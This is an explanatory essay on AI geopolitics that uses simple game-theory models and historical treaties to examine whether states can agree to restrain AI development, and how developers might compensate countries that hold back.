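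Even counting chips is difficult. US officials are investigating possible smuggling of advanced chips to China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and had to write new rules to deal with remote access. An agreement to keep people involved in military decisions would be harder to check, because a drone that waits for human approval may look the same as one that doesn't. Neither government has announced inspections for such an agreement.

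### Growth rates that leave time for a treaty

At 5 percent growth, governments could negotiate for six years before the economic gap made much difference to their armed forces. At 10 percent, the leader's output would be about 1.6 times its rival's after six years, but its forces would be only a tenth larger. Governments would probably still have enough time to negotiate, provided that nobody used the talks as cover for a military build-up.

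At 20 percent growth, negotiators would have to work about as fast as those of SALT I, who took two and a half years to reach an agreement. By then the leader's output would have risen by a factor of 1.5 relative to its rival's, but the leader would have had little time to turn that gain into weapons. Six years of talks would be much riskier, because a leader 2.65 times as rich as its rival could quickly outspend it if the talks failed. Above 30 percent, a treaty negotiated from scratch would probably come too late unless talks had started well before growth took off. Matching announcements like those of 1991 might be the only limits governments could agree on in time.

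Growth is unlikely to jump to such rates suddenly, so governments have more time than these figures imply. In Latham-Proença's central case, where growth takes 15 years to reach 18 percent, prompt adopters are only 1.4 times as rich as late ones after ten years. Governments that began serious talks at the first clear sign of acceleration could finish even a slowly negotiated treaty before the gap became large. The present talks would need to move from reporting incidents to limiting capabilities, which neither side has publicly proposed.

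The more urgent deadline comes from AI that is useful in war before it affects growth. If a few months' lead in AI let a state disable a rival's networks or find its submarines, none of the treaties in the table would have come quickly enough, even with growth at 2 percent. The Shenzhen agreement on military decisions at least addresses that danger, but it restricts who gives the orders without limiting what the systems can do.

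## How the size of the growth premium changes the incentives to hold back

Even with enough time to negotiate, governments will accept restraint only if they prefer it to automating, which depends partly on what they expect their rivals to do. Researchers therefore study the problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They disagree about which game best describes the situation between states, and much of that disagreement is about how large the growth premium is compared with the risk.

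### A game with two states

The following game is an original illustration with arbitrary numbers, not a model from the literature. Two identical states each decide once whether to restrain or automate, and five quantities determine how well they do:

- $G$ is the benefit a state gets from growth if it automates.
- $L$ is what a state gains from being the only one ahead, and what the other loses from being behind.
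- $c_1$ is the cost of the risk that both states bear when one of them automates.
- $c_2$ is the further cost that both bear when the second one automates too.
- $s$ is what spills over to a state that abstains alone, such as cheap imports and new medicines.

| One state's payoff | Rival restrains | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| If it restrains | $0$ | $s-L-c_1$ |
| If it automates | $G+L-c_1$ | $G-c_1-c_2$ |

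If its rival restrains, a state does better by automating when $G+L>c_1$. If its rival automates, the state does better by automating too when $G+L>c_2+s$. This second condition leaves out the first risk cost, $c_1$, because the rival has already created that risk. Both states prefer restraining together to automating together when $G<c_1+c_2$, which leaves out $L$ because neither state gets ahead when both automate.

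A larger growth premium raises $G$, and it probably also raises $L$, because the state left behind loses ground faster. The table shows four cases with $c_1=10$, $c_2=4$ and $s=2$. These values give thresholds of 10 and 6 for $G+L$, and 14 for $G$. Joint restraint is worth 0 in every case.

| $G$ and $L$ | Sole automator | Sole restrainer | Both automate | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | −5 | −10 | −11 | Restraint dominates |
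| 5 and 3 | −2 | −11 | −9 | Stag hunt |
| 9 and 5 | 4 | −13 | −5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 16 and 8 | 14 | −16 | 2 | Both prefer automating |

**Restraint dominates.** Each state does better by restraining whatever the other does, so neither needs a treaty.

**Stag hunt.** The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while each can catch a hare alone. Each state wants to match the other's choice, so joint restraint and joint automation are both equilibria, meaning that neither state can do better by changing its choice alone. With these numbers, a state should restrain if it thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to restrain. That threshold would be 25 percent if $G+L$ were 7 instead of 8, and 75 percent if it were 9. Faster growth therefore increases the trust needed for restraint well before it makes restraint irrational.

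In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by automating, whether or not the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. Trust alone no longer helps, because a state would still want to automate even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. An agreement needs penalties or some other way of changing the payoffs.

In the last case, both states want to automate and both gain from it. Game theorists call this deadlock, although the outcome isn't bad and an agreement wouldn't improve it. People who expect enormous growth and little danger are describing this case.

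If $L$ is always half of $G$, the game changes when $G$ reaches 4, 6.7 and 14. The prisoner's dilemma covers the widest range, from 6.7 to 14, because of rivalry. If $L$ is zero, as it might nearly be between close allies, $G=9$ gives a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma.

The game changes if abstaining alone is fairly comfortable. With $s=10$, which might require the automating state to share some of its gains, a state whose rival automates will automate too only if $G+L$ is above 14. When $G+L$ is between 10 and 14, each state wants to do the opposite of what the other does. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If $G=8$ and $L=4$, a state that automates alone gets 2 and its rival gets −4, while both get −6 if both automate. Each state then has a reason to commit to automation early and publicly, so that its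 rival holds back.

### Growth relative to danger

Multiplying all five quantities by the same number doesn't change the players' incentives, so a larger growth premium makes restraint harder only if it increases by a greater proportion than the danger does. Explosive growth with a serious risk of extinction may therefore create the same incentives as modest growth with modest accidents, even though the stakes are higher.

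Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, reaches a similar result using a model with one parameter, $r$. Two parties each choose whether to let AI systems build their own successors. A party that does so gains a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage $r$ to each party, and two such projects do twice the damage of one. If $r$ is 1/4, both parties gain when both proceed. If it is 3/4, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is 3/2, neither wants to start. Since $r$ measures damage relative to benefit, doubling the benefit would cut $r$ from 3/2 to 3/4, so parties that had no incentive to start would then face a prisoner's dilemma.

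Conitzer then supposes that a second project adds no danger, perhaps because such systems either always end in disaster or never do. With $r$ at 3/2, the game becomes a stag hunt. He compares it to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if the other didn't, but if one is already burning, the other might as well light one too. This is the argument that a rival will build dangerous AI anyway, and it is strongest when $c_2$ is small. Conitzer thinks states could end up in the bad equilibrium out of habit, because they are used to everyone pushing ahead with less dangerous AI.

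Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, bring in growth rates directly. They model two AI companies, but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each company can develop at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. When the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is then a constant $\lambda$ a year, both do at least as well by keeping level with safety research as by racing forever if

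$$\lambda\ge(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

Here $\alpha-\beta$ is the yearly growth of each company's profits when both race, and $g$ is the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum speed of development. The right-hand side is the growth the companies give up by slowing down. Suppose safety research advances at a quarter of the maximum speed. If racing raises profits by 4 percent a year, slowing down is better once the risk reaches 3 percent a year. If racing raises profits by 20 percent a year, the risk has to reach 15 percent. A government would count lost lives as well as lost profits, so it should slow down at a lower risk than these thresholds.

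Growth may also raise $L$ more than it raises $G$. The benefit to citizens may level off as they get rich, as it can in Charles Jones's model, but a state with a lead over its rival can keep gaining weapons and influence. Very fast growth might then leave states in a prisoner's dilemma and never bring them to the point where both gain from automating.

### Which game researchers think states are in

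*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, much like the stag hunt, and not a prisoner's dilemma. It starts from two assumptions that might motivate the United States to race: superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival. On these assumptions, it argues, a race would also raise the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the AI, so a state that wanted to survive should prefer joint restraint. The argument works if the added risk is large enough, but the first assumption also makes $L$ very large, which weakens the case for restraint.

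Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad losing control of AI has to be for states to pause. Each state in their model either races, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI completely safe. A state that pauses can still win, but is less likely to. Suppose two evenly matched states know fairly well what it takes to build superintelligence, and the winner takes everything. By the model's formulas, racing is the only stable outcome if the harm from losing control is less than 1.6 times the value of winning safely, and pausing is the only one if the harm is more than 8.9 times that value. Between those thresholds, each state does best by making the same choice as the other.

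A growth premium can undo a pause in this model. If the harm from a catastrophe were three times the value of winning, the two states could agree to pause. If faster growth then doubled the value of winning, the ratio would fall to 1.5 and both would race. But if the states knew less about what superintelligence requires, the two thresholds could fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners would be less likely to decide the race. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven coauthors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

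Other work also finds that the answer changes with the size of the risk. Root's RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which, in every round, each player does better by developing unsafely, and two unsafe players do better than two safe ones. Over the whole game, however, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Two safe players therefore do better than two unsafe ones if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent.

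### How dangerous a race becomes

States in a race still choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its skill minus the precautions it takes, and the highest score wins. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

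The table applies their formulas to two teams. The importance of skill is how widely the teams' skill can vary relative to the most they can gain by skipping precautions.

| Importance of skill | Enmity | Disaster risk if teams know nobody's skill | If each knows only its own | If each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

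Less enmity always reduces the risk, and more teams usually increase it. With five teams instead of two, the risk in the first row rises from 50 to 80 percent. Information can also increase the risk, because a team that discovers a close rival has a reason to cut corners. A large growth premium would raise enmity in this model if losing meant being outgrown by a rival. But the model assumes that every team races, so it can show how dangerous a race is but not whether states would start one.

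In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. It calls a race decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely, and finds that decisive races are usually more dangerous. It also finds that letting states see each other's capabilities makes a race riskier only if the race is very decisive. In less decisive races, openness reduces the risk, because a state that sees it is far behind has less reason to gamble. If superexponential growth turns a few months' lead into a large and lasting one, it would make the race more decisive, and openness might then increase the risk.

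*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a new technology. In each period, they can wait or use what they have, at some risk to both. A state that is behind usually waits, unless it hates to lose and is close enough to have a chance of winning, in which case it cuts corners on safety. The shared risk falls if it catches up. The laboratory experiment also found that falling behind drives unsafe development. Since a growth premium makes losing worse, a country that has delayed for a few years could become more reckless than one that never delayed.

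Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the total danger, because states become willing to use it sooner. The two-state game gives the same result. In the stag hunt above, suppose safety research reduces $c_1$ from 10 to 7. Automating alone is now worth 1 instead of −2, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If the states had been restraining together, they now both automate and get −6 each instead of 0. A safety improvement large enough to bring $c_1+c_2$ below $G$ would leave both better off than under joint restraint.

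### Repeated play and the time to detect cheating

States that face a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can cooperate by threatening to retaliate. The threat works if each state values the benefits of future cooperation more than what it could gain by cheating now.

Suppose the two states play the same game every year. One breaks an agreement to restrain, and its rival finds out $k$ years later and automates too, permanently. If a payoff next year is worth $\delta$ times the same payoff now, cheating doesn't pay as long as

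$$\delta^k\ge\frac{G+L-c_1}{L+c_2}$$

With $G=9$ and $L=5$, the right-hand side is 4/9. If $\delta$ is 0.9, the agreement holds as long as the rival discovers cheating within about seven and a half years. With $G=13$ and $L=7$, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the right-hand side rises to 10/11 and the rival has to discover cheating within 11 months. Faster growth increases the reward for cheating. It also weakens the threat of retaliation because joint automation becomes less bad, and at $G=16$ retaliation is no longer a punishment.

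The formula assumes the payoff from cheating is the same every year, but a lead compounds. The next table shows how long a cheating state would take to get 10 percent ahead of a rival that keeps its word and grows at 2 percent a year.

| Cheating state's yearly growth | Time to get 10 percent ahead |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3 years |
| 10% | 15 months |
| 20% | 7 months |
| 30% | 5 months |

A state couldn't automate its whole economy in secret, because other countries would notice the new factories and power stations. It could more easily hide advanced AI models it hadn't yet used. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer companies can keep new systems hidden, the more reason they have to break a mutual slowdown, because they can build a larger lead before their rivals respond. They conclude that companies need to know about their rivals' internal AI systems, not just the ones on sale.

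Repetition also supports cooperation only if the game continues. A disaster could end it, and so could a lead so large that the other state can no longer retaliate. A state that expects to gain such a lead soon has little reason to keep its promises. Fast growth would therefore make inspections most valuable at the start of an agreement, before either side has much of a lead.

### Whether governments see the game this way

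Governments act on the payoffs they expect, and people disagree about the growth premium, $G$, by a factor of more than a hundred. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that large economic effects will take decades, which would make $G$ small for any decision taken now. Forecasts of explosive growth make $G$ very large. Two governments considering the same technology could therefore believe they are playing games with different payoffs.

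Suppose one government believes that $G$ is 9 and $L$ is 5, while the other believes that $G$ is 5 and $L$ is 3. The first thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and automates. The second would restrain if its rival did, but it expects its rival to automate, so it automates too. If the second government's numbers are right, both states end up with −9 when they could have had 0. One government with an inflated growth forecast is enough to start the race. Sharing evidence about AI's economic effects might therefore help, if the evidence shows that the premium is modest.

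A state also isn't a single player. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents face elections every four years, which could lead them to favour quick growth over avoiding a danger that might appear later. AI companies that expect large profits may have a different $G$ from the country as a whole. Governments also can't estimate the risks much better than the benefits. Conitzer doubts that anybody understands the dangers of self-improving AI well enough to say how to weigh them.

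Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, object to treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma. They think supporters of racing may overestimate the rewards of winning, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) adds that people use a purported arms race with China to justify abandoning long-established limits on acceptable risk. If so, believing in a race increases the danger even if the rival isn't racing.

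The Soviet Union and the United States went through something similar with long-range missiles. In 1957, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that it was ahead, with 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four, but it went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965.

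The harm done by race talk depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, states would automate regardless of what anyone said about their rival's plans. In the stag hunt above, a government holds back if it thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to do the same, and a few alarming speeches or leaked forecasts could push its estimate below that. Race talk is therefore most dangerous when the growth premium is moderate and joint restraint is still possible.

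## Sharing AI's gains with countries that hold back

A country might also hold back because others pay it to. Under such an agreement, a few states would develop advanced AI within set limits and give the states that abstain a share of the gains. Those states would grow more slowly at home, but their share would offset some of the loss, and fewer projects would compete to build dangerous systems.

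### What a country would have to receive

An abstaining state has no reason to break the bargain as long as

$$T+S\ge B-R$$

Here $T$ is the transfer the country receives, $S$ is what it gains from trade without automating, $B$ is what it would gain by automating, and $R$ is the loss from the extra risk it would bear if it automated. This is the two-state game's condition for holding back while a rival automates, with the transfer added to the spillover $s$.

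Suppose the abstaining states together produce 100 units a year and the AI-developing states produce 400. The abstaining states grow at 2 percent but could grow as fast as the others if they automated. The table ignores trade and risk, so the payment has to cover all the output the abstaining states give up by not automating.

| Year | Payment if developers grow at 5% | Share of developers' output | Payment if developers grow at 20% | Share of developers' output |
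|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.7% | 18 | 3.8% |
| 5 | 17 | 3.4% | 138 | 13.9% |
| 10 | 41 | 6.3% | 497 | 20.1% |

If $q$ is the abstaining states' starting output divided by the developers', and the two groups grow at $b$ and $a$, the share after $t$ years is

$$q\left[1-\left(\frac{1+b}{1+a}\right)^{t}\right]$$

The term in brackets never exceeds one, so in this example the payment can't exceed a quarter of the developers' output, however fast they grow. If trade and the avoided risk covered a third of the gap, the year-ten shares would fall to 4.2 and 13.4 percent. Even after paying 20.1 percent of their output, the developers would be nearly five times as rich as when they started.

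Compensating a rival of equal size is much harder, because $q$ is then one. After ten years of 20 percent growth, the developer would have to give the abstainer four fifths of its own output. Splitting the two countries' combined output equally would give the abstainer only about 60 percent of what it could have had by automating, so trade and the avoided risk would have to be worth the other 40 percent.

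The developers also have to gain from the deal. In Charles Jones's figures, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. At that value, it is worth paying 20 percent of income to remove a yearly extinction risk of about 3.3 percent, or 6.3 percent to remove a risk of about 1 percent. As people got richer, smaller risks would justify the same payments. There is no safety reason to pay abstaining states whose own AI would have been nearly harmless.

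### What the developers could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the most detailed survey of the options. It distinguishes between sharing the resources for building AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money those systems earn. The table adds medicines to these and lists ownership separately from cash.

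| Form of sharing | Does it hand over the restrained capability? | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Only if the recipient can buy chips with it | Future payments only |
| Access to AI services | Partly, since users can learn from the outputs | Yes, at once |
| Computing capacity | Yes, unless someone monitors its use | Yes for cloud services, no for delivered chips |
| Medicines and other finished technology | Rarely for medicines, possibly for robots | Mostly no |
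| Ownership stakes | No, unless owners see technical secrets | Yes, by freezing or seizing them |

How the gains should be shared depends on what the recipient has promised. If it agreed only not to develop frontier AI, access to foreign systems could give it most of the growth it would otherwise lose, and the cash payment could be small. If it agreed not to use general agents at all, the same access would undermine the agreement.

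*Sharing the AI Windfall* describes ways to limit what a developer gives away by granting access. The developer could offer narrow models, or general ones that are one to three generations old, and could slow them down, monitor their use or switch them off. But Davidson's point about customers who train their own models on a system's outputs applies here too. Access also does little for people without a reliable internet connection, who make up a third of the world's population by Dennis and colleagues' figures.

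Computing capacity is the riskiest thing to share because the recipient could use it to train new models. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could check what kind of work their customers' chips are doing. The researchers also warn that sharing technology can encourage a race by bringing a lagging state close enough to have a chance of winning.

Money is safer and more flexible, but the amounts could make a country very dependent. In the 20 percent example, four fifths of the abstaining states' income would come from abroad by year ten. Ownership stakes at least grow with the AI economy, without yearly renegotiation. If capital earned half the developers' income, the abstaining states would need to own about 40 percent of that capital by year ten.

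### Nuclear energy and the ozone layer

In 1953, President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that nuclear states share civilian technology. This initiative, Atoms for Peace, led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, and the United States supplied research reactors and fuel to dozens of countries. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In exchange, Article IV recognises their right to civilian nuclear energy and obliges members to help one another with equipment, materials and information.

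Nine states have nuclear weapons today. In 1963, President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. American security guarantees and the threat of sanctions probably did more to limit the spread than sharing civilian reactors did, though their effects are hard to separate. Sharing reactors also sometimes helped countries develop weapons. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

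The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund is a closer parallel because it pays countries to give something up. Since 1991, rich countries have used it to cover what UNEP, the UN's environment programme, calls "agreed incremental costs", such as the extra cost of converting a refrigerator factory to a safer chemical. Developing countries also got about ten more years to comply, and the treaty restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. China and India joined only after governments had agreed to create the fund.

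According to UN assessments, countries have phased out nearly 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. The *Replenishment Report* (2023) from IGSD, an environmental policy institute, attributes the treaty's success largely to the fund. Cheap substitutes and the trade restrictions surely also helped.

It also cost very little. The Multilateral Fund's *Replenishment* page lists budgets of around 500 million dollars for most three-year periods. The budget for 2024 to 2026 is 965 million, but under UNEP's *Decision XXXV/1*, 429 million of that comes from the previous period's dues and other sources, and governments owe 175 million a year in new contributions. If the abstaining states in the example produced a fifth of current world output, the first payment to them at 5 percent growth would be about 660 billion dollars, nearly 4,000 times those yearly contributions. Factories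 could also keep making refrigerators with another chemical, but a country that forgoes AI may have no substitute that is nearly as productive.

### Proposals for AI

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), the best-known proposal for sharing AI's profits, suggests that AI companies commit to giving away part of any profits that are large relative to the world economy. They would commit before anyone knows which of them will get rich. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that.

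In one example, a company earns 5 trillion dollars in 2060, when world output is 268 trillion, and owes 488 billion under the promise. If the company thought in 2019 that it had a 1 percent chance of such profits, the promise would cost it about 650 million dollars in present value, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. The promise is cheap because the windfall is unlikely, so a company that already expects enormous profits has much less reason to sign.

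The clause was not designed to pay countries for holding back, and it would raise too little money to do so. The 488 billion dollars is less than 0.2 percent of world output in the example. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that companies would evade their commitments. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and promised the excess to a non-profit, an arrangement that Dennis and colleagues compare to a Windfall Clause. By early 2025 it planned to drop the cap to attract investors, and it did so that October.

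Treaty drafts tie the benefits to restraint more directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban very large training runs. It suggests attracting other states with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and pressing reluctant ones with sanctions. Any cluster of more than 16 high-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. The *Summary* (2026) from MIRI, the research institute where Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work, says the draft still permits narrow AI for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation.

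Under this draft, no member develops more advanced AI, so members don't need to compensate each other for unequal growth from it. That makes the agreement much cheaper to sustain than one in which a few states develop AI and pay the rest, but every member forgoes the growth that more advanced AI would bring.

Other drafts use access to chips or markets as the reward:

- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. States that pass inspections could buy large numbers of advanced chips, and members would not export them to anyone else.
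- *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a similar plan in which certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, much as the ozone treaty did with chemicals.
- In *AI 2040*, the plan by Kokotajlo and his coauthors, China puts new data centres in Canada and the United States puts its own in Mongolia. The host countries receive money, jobs and a share of the AI economy, according to the blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*.

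A chip allowance suits countries that want to use AI and are willing to let inspectors limit how they use it, but it is a doubtful reward for a country that has promised to forgo advanced AI.

### Whether the developers would keep paying

If the developers grow at 20 percent a year, their payment rises from about 4 to 20 percent of their output over the decade, while the recipients' share of the two groups' combined output falls from 20 to 5 percent. The developers therefore have more reason to stop paying just as the recipients become less able to object. At 5 percent growth the problem is milder, because the recipients still produce 16 percent of the combined output after ten years.

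States have broken smaller bargains than a promise to share AI's gains with countries that hold back. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea two power reactors, and fuel oil until they were ready, if it froze its plutonium programme. The reactors fell years behind schedule, the United States concluded in 2002 that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium, and the deal collapsed with the reactors unfinished. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for reactor fuel and a Russian promise to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 by seizing Crimea.

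A recipient's best protection may be its ability to start automating again. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that China could halt a frontier programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word. Under MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, a state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, during which the other members can make sure it doesn't keep the means to build superintelligence. Removing the capacity to build dangerous AI is safer, but it also removes the recipients' strongest threat if payments stop.

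Even a halted programme protects a state only for a while. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that a pause between two leading powers holds only while each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. Payments to countries that hold back probably have a similar limit, because once a recipient would need many years to catch up, the developer can stop paying and still keep its lead.

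Reputation might deter states from defaulting, since a state that cheats one partner will find it harder to make deals with others. But *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that reputation matters most if states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which is uncertain. *Sharing the AI Windfall* concedes that advanced AI might eventually let a leading state break almost any commitment with few consequences. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists an open research question about what recourse other states would then have.

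The compensation condition assumes that money can replace any loss, but a state that fears its neighbour may want weapons more than income. France built nuclear weapons by 1960 despite American protection, partly because its leaders doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend French ones. *Sharing the AI Windfall* therefore distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing, which gives other states security capabilities or some control over the most advanced systems. China, for example, might refuse to stop its AI programme for money alone.

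A joint project would be one way to share power. According to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, such a project would be more likely than a purely American one to lead to a formal agreement on sharing the benefits, but also more bureaucratic. A security guarantee and a steady income may be enough for a small ally, but a rival great power would probably not be satisfied without real control.

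Voters might also refuse to pay. The UN has long urged rich countries to give 0.7 percent of national income in foreign aid, but Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that target in 2023. The first payment in the example would take about 0.7 percent of the developers' output even at 5 percent growth. Voters may be more generous when they get something in return. The Marshall Plan, which helped rebuild Western Europe, cost the United States a little over 1 percent of its output a year for about four years, and its supporters defended it as a way to contain communism. Developers would also be paying out of new income, though voters whose wages had fallen because of automation might not feel any richer.

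### Making the promise harder to break

Paying in advance would remove the need for trust, but the developers could afford it only if growth were slow. Over ten years, the payments in the example would total half a year of the developers' starting output if growth were 5 percent, and five years of that output if growth were 20 percent. Investors would discount future payments heavily during a boom, which would lower the second figure, but somebody would still have to lend the money before the growth arrived. It would be more realistic to keep the next year or two of payments in escrow, in a country that neither side controls. If the developers defaulted, the recipients would then have some income while they restarted their own programmes.

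Shared ownership spreads the risk of default over many companies and countries, but a government can still freeze any asset located in its territory, as Western governments did with about 300 billion dollars of Russia's reserves in 2022. Mid-sized countries could instead own an AI developer themselves. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of such countries and cites Airbus as a precedent. The partnership's members would depend less on American promises, but the world would have one more frontier developer.

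Control over the chip supply is more promising for the few countries that have it. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. If the Netherlands and Taiwan were among the recipients, they could stop deliveries when payments stopped. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks Kokotajlo's plan treats such countries as peripheral although they have their own interests and leverage.

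This leverage weakens over time, because installed chips keep working for years and a leader with very capable AI might learn to make its own chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore recommends that governments keep the chip supply chain concentrated while they still can. Poor countries control no part of that chain, so they would have to rely on the Netherlands and Taiwan to act for them.

Recipients could respond faster if they held keys to the data centres. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes proposals in which each signatory holds keys to the others' AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. The data centres in Canada and Mongolia serve a similar purpose, since each power could expect to lose its computing capacity if the deal collapsed. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that either power could then cripple the other's economy for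 reasons unrelated to AI safety. A country that depended less on AI might gain an advantage by destroying both sides' chips. That danger grows as the economy relies more on those chips, so keys that stop only new training would be safer than keys that stop everything.

### Evidence that a bargain could hold

The Multilateral Fund shows that rich countries can keep up small payments for more than 30 years, through many changes of government. A payment that rose automatically with the developers' AI revenue and continued through a serious dispute with the recipients would be better evidence for an AI bargain. It would be especially convincing if some recipients no longer had any way to enforce the payment.

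Governments could test the technical parts sooner. They could give several countries keys to one data centre and check that training stops, but ordinary services keep running, when any country withholds its key. They could also measure how long a paused AI programme takes to restart and compare that with how long the money in escrow would last.

AI still adds little to growth, so developers could start payments now at low cost. If they missed payments while the bill was below 1 percent of their output, recipients would have little reason to expect them to pay 20 percent later.
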